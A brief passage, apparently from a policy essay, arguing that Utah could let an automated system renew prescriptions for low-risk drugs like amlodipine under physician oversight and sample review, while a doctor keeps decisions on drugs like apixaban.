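If such a physician is in place and the independent review confirms the early figures, Utah would have a good case for letting the system renew the woman's amlodipine without prior approval. A doctor should still decide whether to renew the man's apixaban. Under this arrangement, the system would have discretion over one task, for certain drugs, while people check samples of its work. It would still lack professional autonomy, because the physician, the company and the state would be meeting conditions that a professional has to meet herself.
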